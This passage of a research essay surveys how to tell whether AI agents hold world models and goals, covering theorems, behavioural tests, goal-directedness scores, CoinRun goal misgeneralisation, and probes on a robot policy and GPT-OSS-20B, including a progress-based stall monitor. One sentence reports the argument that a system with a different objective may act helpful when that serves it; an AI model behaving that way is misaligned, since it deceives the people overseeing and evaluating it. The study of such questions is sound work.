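The experimenter supplies the goals and observes how the agent's choice changes when the goal changes, so the procedure applies only to agents that accept many goals. The theorem does not cover agents with one fixed goal, so the corridor policy, which reaches its goal without a model, is not a counterexample. The theorem also does not cover agents that see only part of the state, like the one in the T-maze.

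An agent can "contain" a world model without storing it explicitly. Suppose an agent is just an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. No entry in the table is 0.8, but we could work that number out by looking up the agent's choices for r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the table contains a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. They state explicitly that they proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

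They add that a capable agent's activations must also encode the model, since the policy is a function of the activations. I would qualify that, because each question yields one choice and the probability estimate comes from comparing choices across many questions. The activations from any single run therefore need not contain the probability in any form, and a probe could fail to find it even though the theorem holds.

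Conversely, an agent might have an accurate model inside it but plan badly, and so fail at too many goals for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that probing could then find knowledge that their procedure misses. Being able to recover a model from an agent's behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent represents it inside, or vice versa.

### Certifying a model piece by piece

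The assumption of competence at every goal up to depth n is demanding. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. This result suggests asking which parts of the environment an agent must know. It does not refute the earlier theorem, whose proof uses only a small family of goals.

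Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best achievable success rate depends on that transition alone. For each transition that passes, and for δ below 0.5, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, this bound is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the older one. But its second term does not shrink as goals get deeper, so for the same P and δ the older bound is tighter beyond a depth of about 530.

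Deciding whether a transition passes the test also requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it. We can therefore use the test to check what an agent knows about an environment we already understand, but not to discover an unknown one. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore can't tell whether the agent has a wrong model or plans badly with a right one.

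A maze with 625 states had a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. These agents planned with an explicit model built from random exploration, so the experiment shows that the test can pick out the accurate parts of a model that is known to be there. It can't show that a model would form in an agent built without one.

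### What a theorem about goals would need

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure derives the world model from the policy and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is thus the counterpart for goals, but it has a known difficulty, which is that one policy fits many goals. For example, always moving right is the best way to reach cell 4 but also a good way to stay out of cell 0. They cite a result that an agent's reward can be fully determined only from its optimal policies in several environments.

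A parallel theorem would therefore keep the goal fixed and vary the environment. If an agent kept reaching the same end efficiently after someone moved the walls or swapped the effects of its actions, an observer could rule out more and more of the other goals it might have. But the agent still might not store the goal anywhere, even though an observer could again recover it from the policy, since a large enough lookup table would behave the same way.

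The T-maze argument goes slightly further, since it shows that something inside the agent must vary with the target when nothing outside the agent indicates it. This does not prove that the agent represents the goal explicitly, because it might use an unrelated code for the same target in every place it visits. With ten targets and a hundred places, an agent that stored the target separately from the place would need ten target codes, while this agent could use a thousand codes, none of which specifies a target separately from the situation.

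A theorem about explicit goals would therefore probably have to limit the agent's size to rule out the wasteful design. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* offers an analogy from computer science. A machine that can follow several branches at once always has an equivalent that follows only one, but the equivalent usually needs exponentially more internal states. The two machines respond identically, so an observer can't tell them apart from their responses alone, but might be able to if the number of states were limited.

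The same post's conjecture that agents with goal-directed behaviour also have goal-directed mechanisms is not necessarily true. The corridor policy is a counterexample for simple goals. Even with complicated goals and diverse environments, the conjecture can fail if there is no limit on the agent's size, because a large enough table could produce the same behaviour. The post raises the question of how much "cached optimization" a set of heuristics can hold.

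A claim about what an agent probably contains is more promising than one about what it must contain. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a 2022 post by johnswentworth, discusses a theorem of this kind that nobody had yet proved. It would show that a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of states very probably has a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as, for example, the system gets larger. Even this conclusion leaves out the goal, although *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* adds "some kind of value representation" to the world model and search process.

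In the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, one difficulty raised was that a nuclear bomb also brings about its end state very reliably. A commenter suggested requiring that the actions be specific to the starting situation. That would exclude the bomb and the corridor policy, but not a machine that steers towards a lamp, which adjusts its actions to the situation without needing a world model or a search. The premise probably has to require success in more situations than an agent of limited size could handle by reaction or memorisation. Training does sometimes produce agent-like structure. For example, researchers have found plans inside a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but that doesn't establish that an equally good player would need them.

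## Testing an agent from outside by disturbing it

Theorems don't settle what any particular agent contains, but experimenters can learn a good deal about an agent without examining its internals. They can push it off course, move its target or change the target's value, then compare its response with those expected from different designs.

### What the agent holds steady

Perceptual control theory, the approach behind the hand-built Breakout player, has a procedure called the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses that the agent is keeping some quantity steady, gently disturbs that quantity, and checks whether the agent's actions cancel the disturbance. If they don't, the guess was probably wrong and the experimenter tries another quantity.

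Suppose a drone hovers in gusty wind, and we guess that it is keeping its height steady. Let d be the change in height that the gusts would cause alone, and a the change that the drone's corrections would cause alone. The actual change is q = d + a, and its variance is

Var(q) = Var(d) + Var(a) + 2 Cov(d, a)

Suppose the variance of the gusts, Var(d), is 100 and the variance of the corrections, Var(a), is 96. If the gusts and corrections are uncorrelated, the height should have a variance of 196. If we observe a variance of 4 instead, their covariance must be −96. This is a correlation of −0.98, so the corrections cancel nearly all of the wind's effect on the height.

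William Powers's usual index for this is the stability factor:

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

Here it is 1 − √(196/4) = −6. A value of zero means the agent does not resist the disturbance, and stronger control gives more negative values. A positive value means the agent's actions make the disturbance worse, as they did for the controller with delayed readings.

With these numbers, the correlation between the drone's height and its corrections is exactly zero, because Cov(q, a) = −96 + 96. Someone who looked for a link between what the drone senses and what it does would find none, even though the drone is controlling its height. The link appears only when we compare the corrections with the disturbance.

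A marble in a bowl also comes back when someone pushes it. Experimenters therefore need to check that the resistance comes from the agent's own actions, and that it disappears when they stop the agent from sensing the quantity. The corridor agent that always moves right fails the test for a different reason. If we carry it from cell 3 back to cell 0, it walks to cell 4 again, but its actions don't depend on the disturbance, because it would have moved right anyway.

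The test can also distinguish what an agent controls from what it brings about. The Breakout player clears the wall, but if we put some bricks back, its paddle would keep following the ball by the same rule. If we shift the ball sideways, the paddle moves to restore the distance between them.

Two quantities that normally change together are harder to separate. Over flat ground in steady weather, a drone that keeps a constant distance from the ground behaves like one that keeps a constant air pressure. Over a hill, only the first climbs, but the experimenter has to think of testing over one. The disturbance must also not be too strong. If a gust overwhelms the motors, we learn how powerful they are, but not whether the drone was acting to hold its height.

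### Separating a goal from a habit

An agent may control a quantity out of habit, so some tests change the goal or the route to it. Moving a visible target is not very informative, since an agent with a simple policy of approaching a lamp will also follow the lamp when it moves.

Blocking the usual path is a harder test for simple policies. Suppose we put a U-shaped barrier between the agent and the lamp, with the open side facing the agent. An agent that always moves towards the lamp gets stuck inside the U, because the way out leads away from the lamp at first. An agent that gets round the barrier at the first attempt must be doing more than moving towards the lamp, but it could just be following a rule for walls. It could also have learned the reaction from similar barriers in training, so the test is most informative when the obstacle is new.

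Outcome devaluation makes the outcome worthless without changing the target or the route. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. Rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind without having to press. The experimenters then made some rats averse to the lever's pellets and others averse to the other kind, by following those pellets with an injection that caused nausea. When the rats returned to the lever, the first group pressed less than the second. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone does not explain the difference.

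The lever delivered no pellets during this final test. If it had, the rats could have learned from each unpleasant pellet to press less, which requires only a habit that weakens when punished. Because they pressed less without that experience, their pressing must have depended on some link between the lever, the particular food and that food's current value. Adams reported a year later that rats with much longer training on the lever kept pressing after devaluation. The same action can therefore depend on its outcome at first and later become a habit.

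Devaluation has to be adapted for neural networks. Engineers usually stop updating a policy once training ends, and most policies do not receive the reward as an input. If an engineer then sets the reward for coffee to zero, a robot with such a policy will keep making coffee, whatever it represents internally, because the change does not alter its inputs or its weights. A fair test has to devalue the outcome in a way the agent can observe, such as showing it that the cup is already full. The agent must also not have been trained on that situation, since training could have taught it to stop whenever it sees a full cup.

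### When training fits two goals

The drone over flat ground has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and co-authors trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They trained another agent to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent often went to that corner anyway.

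Training could not have distinguished these goals, because a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end would have arrived at the same moments in every run and changed the network in the same way. More training on the same levels wouldn't distinguish them either, but training on levels with the coin in other places would.

Langosco and co-authors called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them for an unintended purpose. The experiment shows that the coin does not reliably determine where the agent goes. It doesn't show that the agent has "the end of the level" as an explicit goal, because a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour. Mirror-image levels could help to distinguish the two, since an agent with that habit would run away from the end of the level. Other researchers later studied this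 question in the maze agent by altering activations inside its network.

This makes good performance weak evidence about an agent's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that the evidence gets weaker as AI systems become more capable, because a system with a different objective may behave helpfully when that serves its objective.

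### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

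To make the prediction, they need a model of an agent that pursues the goal with more or less skill. For a single decision, the model chooses action a in situation s with probability

π(a|s) = exp(β · U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(a′, s))

Here U(a, s) is the expected utility of the action, the sum is over all available actions, and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. When β is zero, the choice is random. For any level of success, this model makes the fewest further assumptions about how the agent behaves, which is the "maximum entropy" part. If n actions are available, the score is the average of

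log π(a|s) − log(1/n)

over the actions the agent actually takes, with β set to whatever value makes the score highest. For a series of decisions, U also includes later consequences and the score is a sum over the decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is log 2, or 0.69, which gives that choice a probability of 80% in the model. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50 under this model and −0.69 under random choice, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese gets the same score, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues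 note that one could give avoidance a negative score instead.

The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The score fell towards zero as more of the agent's actions became random. It also fell when the goal was enlarged from one square to four, even though the agent was still acting optimally. More policies achieve an easier goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

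They also ran a version that searches for the goal that best fits the agent's behaviour. Its score stayed high when the goal got bigger, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if those were its only goal. As in CoinRun, a broad goal and a narrow one fit the same behaviour.

The measure depends heavily on which variables the researcher considers. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. An agent may also score low because the researcher left out the variable it pursues. The score also depends on the situations the agent encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence and suggest that methods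 that look inside the network could have advantages.

I think the corridor agent shows the limitation most clearly. It always moves right, which is the best policy for reaching cell 4, so it gets the maximum score, 0.69 for each choice between left and right, even though it has no goal inside it. By Dennett's standard this score is correct, because the goal predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly. But we can't use the score to decide whether an agent represents its goal.

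### Adjusting for what the agent is able to do

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may miss the cheese however much it wants it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from what they call goal-directedness, an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

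An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, for an average utility of 0.6. If it can smell the right direction only 80% of the time, it is doing as well as it can and its GD is 1. If it can always smell the right direction, its GD is 0.6.

The difficult part is finding the score at full ability. Everitt and colleagues used simple block-building tasks that they could split into parts. In one task, a language model had to pick two blocks from a set of three to five and stack them into the tallest possible tower. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about a tenth of the block's height. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated a builder that made estimation errors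 of the same size and always stacked the two blocks with the highest estimates. They used the simulated builder's average tower height as the score at full ability.

Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still seemed to fall somewhat short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure them again, but started building without doing so.

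In a more demanding task, the models had to plan and build two towers of similar height while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes added a distracting passage from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still had very high GD. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the others on the whole task, so its GD was lower.

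In another test, a tower fell after reaching a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models with higher goal-directedness tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, while telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it.

Everitt and colleagues tested whether the models did worse on the larger tasks because the conversations were longer. They took the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single long conversation, and the models generally did better than on the undivided task. Length therefore doesn't explain most of the shortfall, at least for those models.

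Another assumption is that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. If a model also makes little effort on the small task, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its GD. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Training may have taught a model to be brief, so taking few measurements could serve that goal instead. The models are from early 2025 and worked only with blocks, so their scores may not carry over to current models or other tasks.

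High GD, like MacDermott and colleagues' score, doesn't settle whether an agent has an internal goal. A program could do very well by following a fixed list of steps, measuring every block ten times and then stacking the two with the highest averages. Persistence can mislead too. Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, which looks like dedication if we only count measurements.

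### Foraging without a separate world model

Both measures reduce behaviour to a single score. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) instead studied trained agents much as biologists study animals. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96 by 96 grid with food, water, obstacles and predators. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. Food runs out where the agent eats, so the agent has to move on and come back later. The layout is different in each episode.

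The agent has four levels to maintain: health, food, drink and energy. It receives a reward of 0.5 per step when all four are above the halfway mark, and 0.2 less for each one below. This rewards staying alive and well supplied, with no separate reward for exploring or returning to a particular place. The main agents had a recurrent network with a 512-unit memory layer that carries information from step to step. They had no separate model of the environment for simulating possible moves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion steps and then tested it in new layouts without further learning.

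In a new layout, the agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point. Later they went back to food patches they had found, often by direct routes. To find out how the agents chose a patch, the researchers compared the one an agent went to with the others it could have revisited. They treated the choice as made 50 steps before the agent ate. The agents preferred patches they had visited more recently, and those where they had seen more food animals and eaten less. They avoided patches where they had met more predators.

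Memory was important for this. Agents with no recurrent network tended to get trapped in small loops and survived for much less time. A policy that reacts only to the present view therefore poorly explains the successful agents, since most of the patches they returned to were out of sight.

It is less clear that the agents were planning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its memory layer better than chance, and they interpret this as evidence of a planning horizon. But if an agent follows regular routes, its future position is predictable even if it never compares possible futures. The researchers also mostly observed the agents' choices rather than disturbing them. Informative tests would be to fill an agent's food level when the agent is halfway to a distant patch, or to move the agent to another part of the grid and see whether it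 sets off in the right direction.

Another caveat is that the researchers trained some agents, including those in the patch-choice analysis, to output their own position relative to the starting point as a second objective. When the researchers removed this objective, they could no longer predict position from the memory layer better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. The position code therefore came from an objective that rewarded it directly, although the paper describes the planning-like behaviour as arising "purely through emergent dynamics".

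However, removing the objective had little effect on the agents' visible movement patterns. The planning-like movement may therefore not depend on the position code the researchers found, even if that code helps agents survive in large spaces. I think ForageWorld is good evidence that a network can forage flexibly from memory without a separate world model, but weak evidence about whether the network plans or stores a goal.

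### How far behaviour can be extrapolated

Even if an agent has a world model and a goal, its past behaviour may not determine what it will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much it determines. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its internal model predicts is best, and that this model is correct about the effects of every decision in the environment where we observed the agent. They then ask which decisions we can rule out after we change the environment.

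Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. A works for two in five patients and B for three in five. Two in five patients have a certain level of blood pressure, and among these, A works for half and B for all. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that sets blood pressure to this level. Which treatment will the AI choose?

The drug changes nothing for the two in five who already had that blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of them and A for half, so they contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's advantage in the overall success rate. Nobody has seen how the other three in five respond at this blood pressure. The AI might believe that B would work for all of them and A for none, or the reverse, so they could add anything from −0.6 to +0.6. The AI could therefore estimate B's total advantage at anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8, and we can't rule out either choice.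 Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the observations, with B's advantage at 0.6 in one and −0.4 in the other.

In a case like this, we can rule out a treatment only if its known disadvantage is larger than the share of patients we have no evidence about. If nine in ten patients already had the relevant blood pressure, and those patients gave B an advantage of 0.2, the rest could change the total by only 0.1 either way, and the AI would have to choose B. Observing the agent in several altered environments also narrows the possibilities, which is a good reason to disturb it in many ways instead of watching it for longer in one setting.

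Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows some part of its environment has changed, but we know nothing about how, we can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour. The same is true if the agent's real goal has no known relation to the one we observe. If the two goals are closely related, its past behaviour still gives us some information. For example, if at least 90% of the patients who count as recovered by our standard also count as recovered by the AI's, B's advantage lies between −0.64 and +0.82.

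These results concern what the agent will do, and their world model is only a mathematical description of its choices. Even perfect prediction would not show what mechanism produces those choices. Researchers in perceptual control theory often simulate a loop that compares a perceived quantity with a reference value. If the simulation closely matches an organism's movements, they treat this as evidence that the organism contains such a loop. But a very different mechanism can match the movements equally well.

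Suppose one controller keeps a quantity x at 10 by making the correction 0.5 · (10 − x). Another looks up the same correction in a table, which has an entry for every value of x from 0 to 20 that its sensor can distinguish. At x = 8 both correct by 1, and at x = 12 both correct by −1. The test for the controlled variable would find that both control x, hold it at 10 and resist disturbances equally strongly. But only the first stores its target as a separate number, which we could change to 12. To move the second controller's target, we would have to rewrite nearly every entry in the table. Pushing x to 25 might reveal the difference, because the table has no entry for that value. Disturbances that keep x within the table's range cannot distinguish the two controllers, so an experimenter would have to examine or change the numbers inside them.

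## Reading progress from an agent's activations

Nobody assigns meanings such as "target" or "steps left" to the numbers a trained network computes. The language-model part of a current robot policy, for example, computes 2,048 of these numbers at every layer for each piece of its input. Researchers therefore train probes to test whether some combination of them tracks the agent's progress. Recent studies have tried this on a robot policy, a language model in a grid world, coding agents, and models that reason in text before they answer.

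### How a probe study works

Suppose we want to know whether the robot arm that carries blocks to a tray encodes its progress. We record its activations at every step of a few hundred runs and label each step. The most convenient label is the fraction of the run's time remaining, 1 − t/T at step t of a run of T steps, because we can calculate it from the recording alone. However, this label treats time as progress, so it keeps falling even while the gripper is jammed and the block gets no nearer to the tray. The remaining distance would be a better label, but someone has to define it for each task, which is easy for moving a block to a tray but hard for repairing a program.

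A linear probe predicts the label from the activations z by a weighted sum:

φ(z) = w · z + b

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that bring the predictions closest to the labels. For a numerical label, researchers usually report R², the share of the label's variation that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. For a yes-or-no label, they usually report the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" example higher than a random "no" example. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

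The probe's test result depends on which examples experimenters keep out of its training. If they hold out single steps, nearly identical neighbouring steps remain in the training data. If they hold out whole runs, the probe can still learn the landmarks of each task, such as a pear being above the plate when a fifth of the time is left. Holding out whole tasks is stricter, because the probe can then use only what different tasks have in common.

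Another control is to train a second probe of the same kind on randomly shuffled labels. If it fits them nearly as well as the first probe fits the real labels, this kind of probe is flexible enough to memorise its examples, and the first probe's success is weak evidence about the activations. But shuffling breaks every link between activations and labels, including links through elapsed time or task difficulty. Passing this control therefore shows that the activations carry something related to the label, but that could be elapsed time or difficulty instead of progress.

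To find out what the probe depends on, experimenters change the input on purpose. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, give formal versions of the three tests. Let ζ(x) be the true value of the quantity for input x, z(x) the activations at one layer, and L a penalty for prediction errors. The probe's risk over K examples is

R = (1/K) Σ L(φ(z(xₖ)), ζ(xₖ))

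The quantity is weakly decodable if this risk is low on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. Now let 𝒯 be a deliberate change to the input. The quantity is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, also has a low risk on the changed inputs:

R = (1/K) Σ L(φ(z(𝒯(xₖ))), ζ(𝒯(xₖ)))

Their example is a probe for the height of whatever object the instruction names. If every training instruction names the red mug, the probe can succeed by always reading that mug's height. An instruction to pick up the blue bowl would reveal this, because the probe would still read the height of the mug.

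Steerability requires writing to the activations. The experimenter shifts them along the probe's own weights:

z̃ = z(x) + (ζ(𝒯(x)) − ζ(x)) / ‖w‖² · w

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 0.3 and 0.4, so that ‖w‖² = 0.25. To lower the probe's reading by 0.2, we add −0.8 times the weights, which subtracts 0.24 from the first activation and 0.32 from the second. The experimenter then compares the agent's actions with those it takes when the input really changes:

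R_S = (1/K) Σ d(π(z̃(xₖ)), π(z(𝒯(xₖ))))

In this formula, π(z) is the distribution over actions given activations z, and d measures how different two distributions are. The shift always changes the probe's reading, but the actions may not change if the rest of the network doesn't use the same weighted sum.

### Time left in a robot's task

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied these tests to π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Most of π0.5 is PaliGemma, which Google trained on images and text, and a smaller network produces the movements. They studied a version that was trained further on 500 demonstrations of each of the ten tabletop tasks in the simulator VLABench, such as putting a named fruit on a plate.

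A linear probe at the first language-model layer predicted their label, the share of time left, with an R² of 0.95 on runs outside its training data. More flexible probes did far better on the true labels than on shuffled ones. As they describe it, π0.5 receives only the current camera images, the robot's joint readings and the instruction, so the accuracy can't come from a clock inside the policy. The probe must be estimating the time left from how things look at that moment. Demonstrations of one task usually pass through the same stages in the same order, so a single image can indicate the stage quite precisely.

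Much of the signal may come from the scene alone. Probes also recovered the time left from PaliGemma before any robot training, though clearly less well than from the robot policies. A model therefore does not have to be pursuing a task for probes to read progress from its activations. Training on a large collection of robot data improved the signal, and the extra training on VLABench added little.

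Another control used a linear probe on the raw observations. After training on 50 runs of a task in which the robot adds a condiment to a dish, the probe had an average error of 12 on other runs of the task, where progress is measured from 0 to 1. A probe on π0.5's activations had an average error of 0.10. This shows that the network's processing makes progress much easier to read. But a linear probe on raw pixels is a weak baseline because it can hardly recognise even simple objects, and a general vision network would provide a fairer comparison.

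Probes trained to read progress on some tasks also generalize only partly to others. Probes trained on a single task had an average R² of about 0.05 on the remaining tasks. The average rose to about 0.37 with three training tasks and then levelled off. R² ranged from negative values to 0.85 depending on which tasks were used for training.

The first probe failed the test of strong decodability. Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the target in the instructions for recorded runs, for example changing "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", while keeping the images and joint readings the same. The probe's output hardly changed, so it was tracking the scene rather than progress on the instructed task.

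The robot behaved in much the same way. When the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, it still went for the original fruit in all ten runs. When they kept the instruction but swapped the fruit's position with another object's, the robot grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 runs, though some of the others may have been failed grasps. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the policy had memorised the usual layout. A probe that ignored the new instruction was therefore giving a fair estimate of the robot's progress on what it was actually doing.

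They then trained a second probe to respond to the instruction. It received pairs of activations from the same moment, one with the original instruction and one with a swapped instruction. Training penalised it unless it predicted more time left for the swapped version, by a margin that grew as the run went on. At the eleventh layer, the new probe predicted nearly 1, or no progress, under swapped instructions and still tracked progress under the original ones, though with an R² of only 0.33. Such probes did not work at all in the first five layers and began to work around the sixth and seventh, perhaps because the earliest layers have not yet combined the instruction with the images.

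Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability, but it does not meet their definition, which requires the probe to handle changed inputs without retraining on them. The labels are also only a proxy for progress, because every swapped instruction got the label "no progress", even if the gripper was right beside the newly named fruit. The probe could do well by detecting a mismatch between the instruction and the scene, without estimating progress on the new task. The result does show that the activations carry information about the instruction, even though the instruction had little effect on the robot's movements.

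The steering test shifted the first layer's activations to correspond to a point a fifth of the run later. Probes at later layers showed no change in progress, and the resulting actions stayed far from the demonstration's actions at that later point. The test covered one direction, one layer and one size of shift, with five injections in each of five demonstrations, so other ways of writing progress into the network might still work.

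### A monitor built from the probe

Even a quantity that the policy does not use can be useful to someone watching it. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a stall detector that compares the probe's reading with a schedule:

V(t) = φ(z) − (1 − t / E[T])

E[T] is the usual length of a successful run with that instruction. If a task usually takes 40 steps, half the time should be left at step 20. A reading of 0.8 instead of 0.5 at that point gives V = 0.3. The detector raises an alarm when V exceeds a threshold.

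They tested the stall detector on six tasks by adding noise, blur, colour shifts or black patches to the camera images partway through a run. They compared it with two versions of SAFE, which trains a small network on the policy's activations to recognise failures and, unlike the stall detector, needs labelled examples of disturbed runs. The table gives the AUC for telling disturbed runs from normal ones.

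| Detector | New tasks | New kinds of disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Progress probe with schedule | 0.851 | 0.960 |
| SAFE, feedforward version | 0.917 | 0.894 |
| SAFE, recurrent version | 0.838 | 0.857 |

The progress detector did less well at judging single moments within a run. On new tasks, its AUC for these judgments was 0.833, compared with 0.935 for the feedforward version of SAFE.

Some of the success on whole runs may come from the schedule. If a run that should take 40 steps is still going at step 60, the schedule stands at −0.5, so V is 0.5 even when the probe reads zero. A timer would also catch this run, but the comparison does not include one. The image disturbances also alter the activations directly, so the probe's reading may stall because the picture is blurred rather than because the robot has stopped making progress. Adding blur to recordings of successful runs would show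 whether blur alone makes the reading stall.

An operator also has to choose the threshold, and can do so simply with conformal prediction, a statistical method that other failure detectors use. The operator records the highest V in each of 99 normal runs and sets the threshold at the fifth highest of these values. Another normal run of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm.

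This detector is a monitor in the full sense, but the researchers supplied the schedule, the comparison and the alarm. The experiment provides no evidence that π0.5 makes such a comparison itself.

### Maps and distances in a grid world

A grid world allows a better label for progress than elapsed time, because the length of the shortest route to the goal is known from every square. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, in this setting. The model receives the whole grid as text, reasons briefly and chooses one move at a time.

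The researchers first tested the model on 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. In full mazes, it did so 67% of the time. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as moving right.

The model was less reliable when the grid contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt does not always suppress this association.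 Ngo and colleagues described a similar tendency to seek keys in agents trained by reward.

The model did much worse when most of the grid was hidden until the model came near. It kept returning to places it had already explored and walked into known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model from late 2025, made the same kinds of mistake. Both reasoned almost entirely about the next move from the current square and rarely about earlier moves. Success in the open grids therefore doesn't show that these models keep a reliable record of their progress.

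The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. Given the activations and the coordinates of one square, the probe predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and 76% on 11 by 11 grids. It usually labelled the goal's true position as the goal, along with several squares around it. Its most likely position for the goal was on average less than two squares from the true one, even on the largest grids.

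A linear probe scored only 39% on the 11 by 11 grids. The researchers take this as a sign that the map is encoded non-linearly, but a linear probe with this input could not reproduce a maze from any encoding. It gives each type of square a score of the form c + ax + by, where x and y are the coordinates and the activations affect only c. The boundary between two types is then always a straight line with the same slope in every grid, so the probe cannot mark scattered walls. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test. The flexible probe's score also needs a baseline, since the outer edge of a grid is always wall and the coordinates partly reveal which squares are on the edge.

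On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the map decoded from its activations. The researchers attribute many of these mistakes to a blurred map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, some mistakes would look sensible even on a randomly wrong map, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves less accurately than the true grid did (82.5% against 87%). Allowing up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal raised the decoded map's accuracy above the true grid's, but this would raise the figure for almost any agent, since more moves then count as right.

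Probes predicted the distance to the goal with an average error of about three steps. The best R² was 0.47, from a linear probe after the model had reasoned. Since the label is the length of the shortest route, a count of the steps taken would not be enough to predict it. Grid size might help, though, because routes tend to be longer in larger grids. The researchers do not report how well the probes predict distance among grids of the same size.

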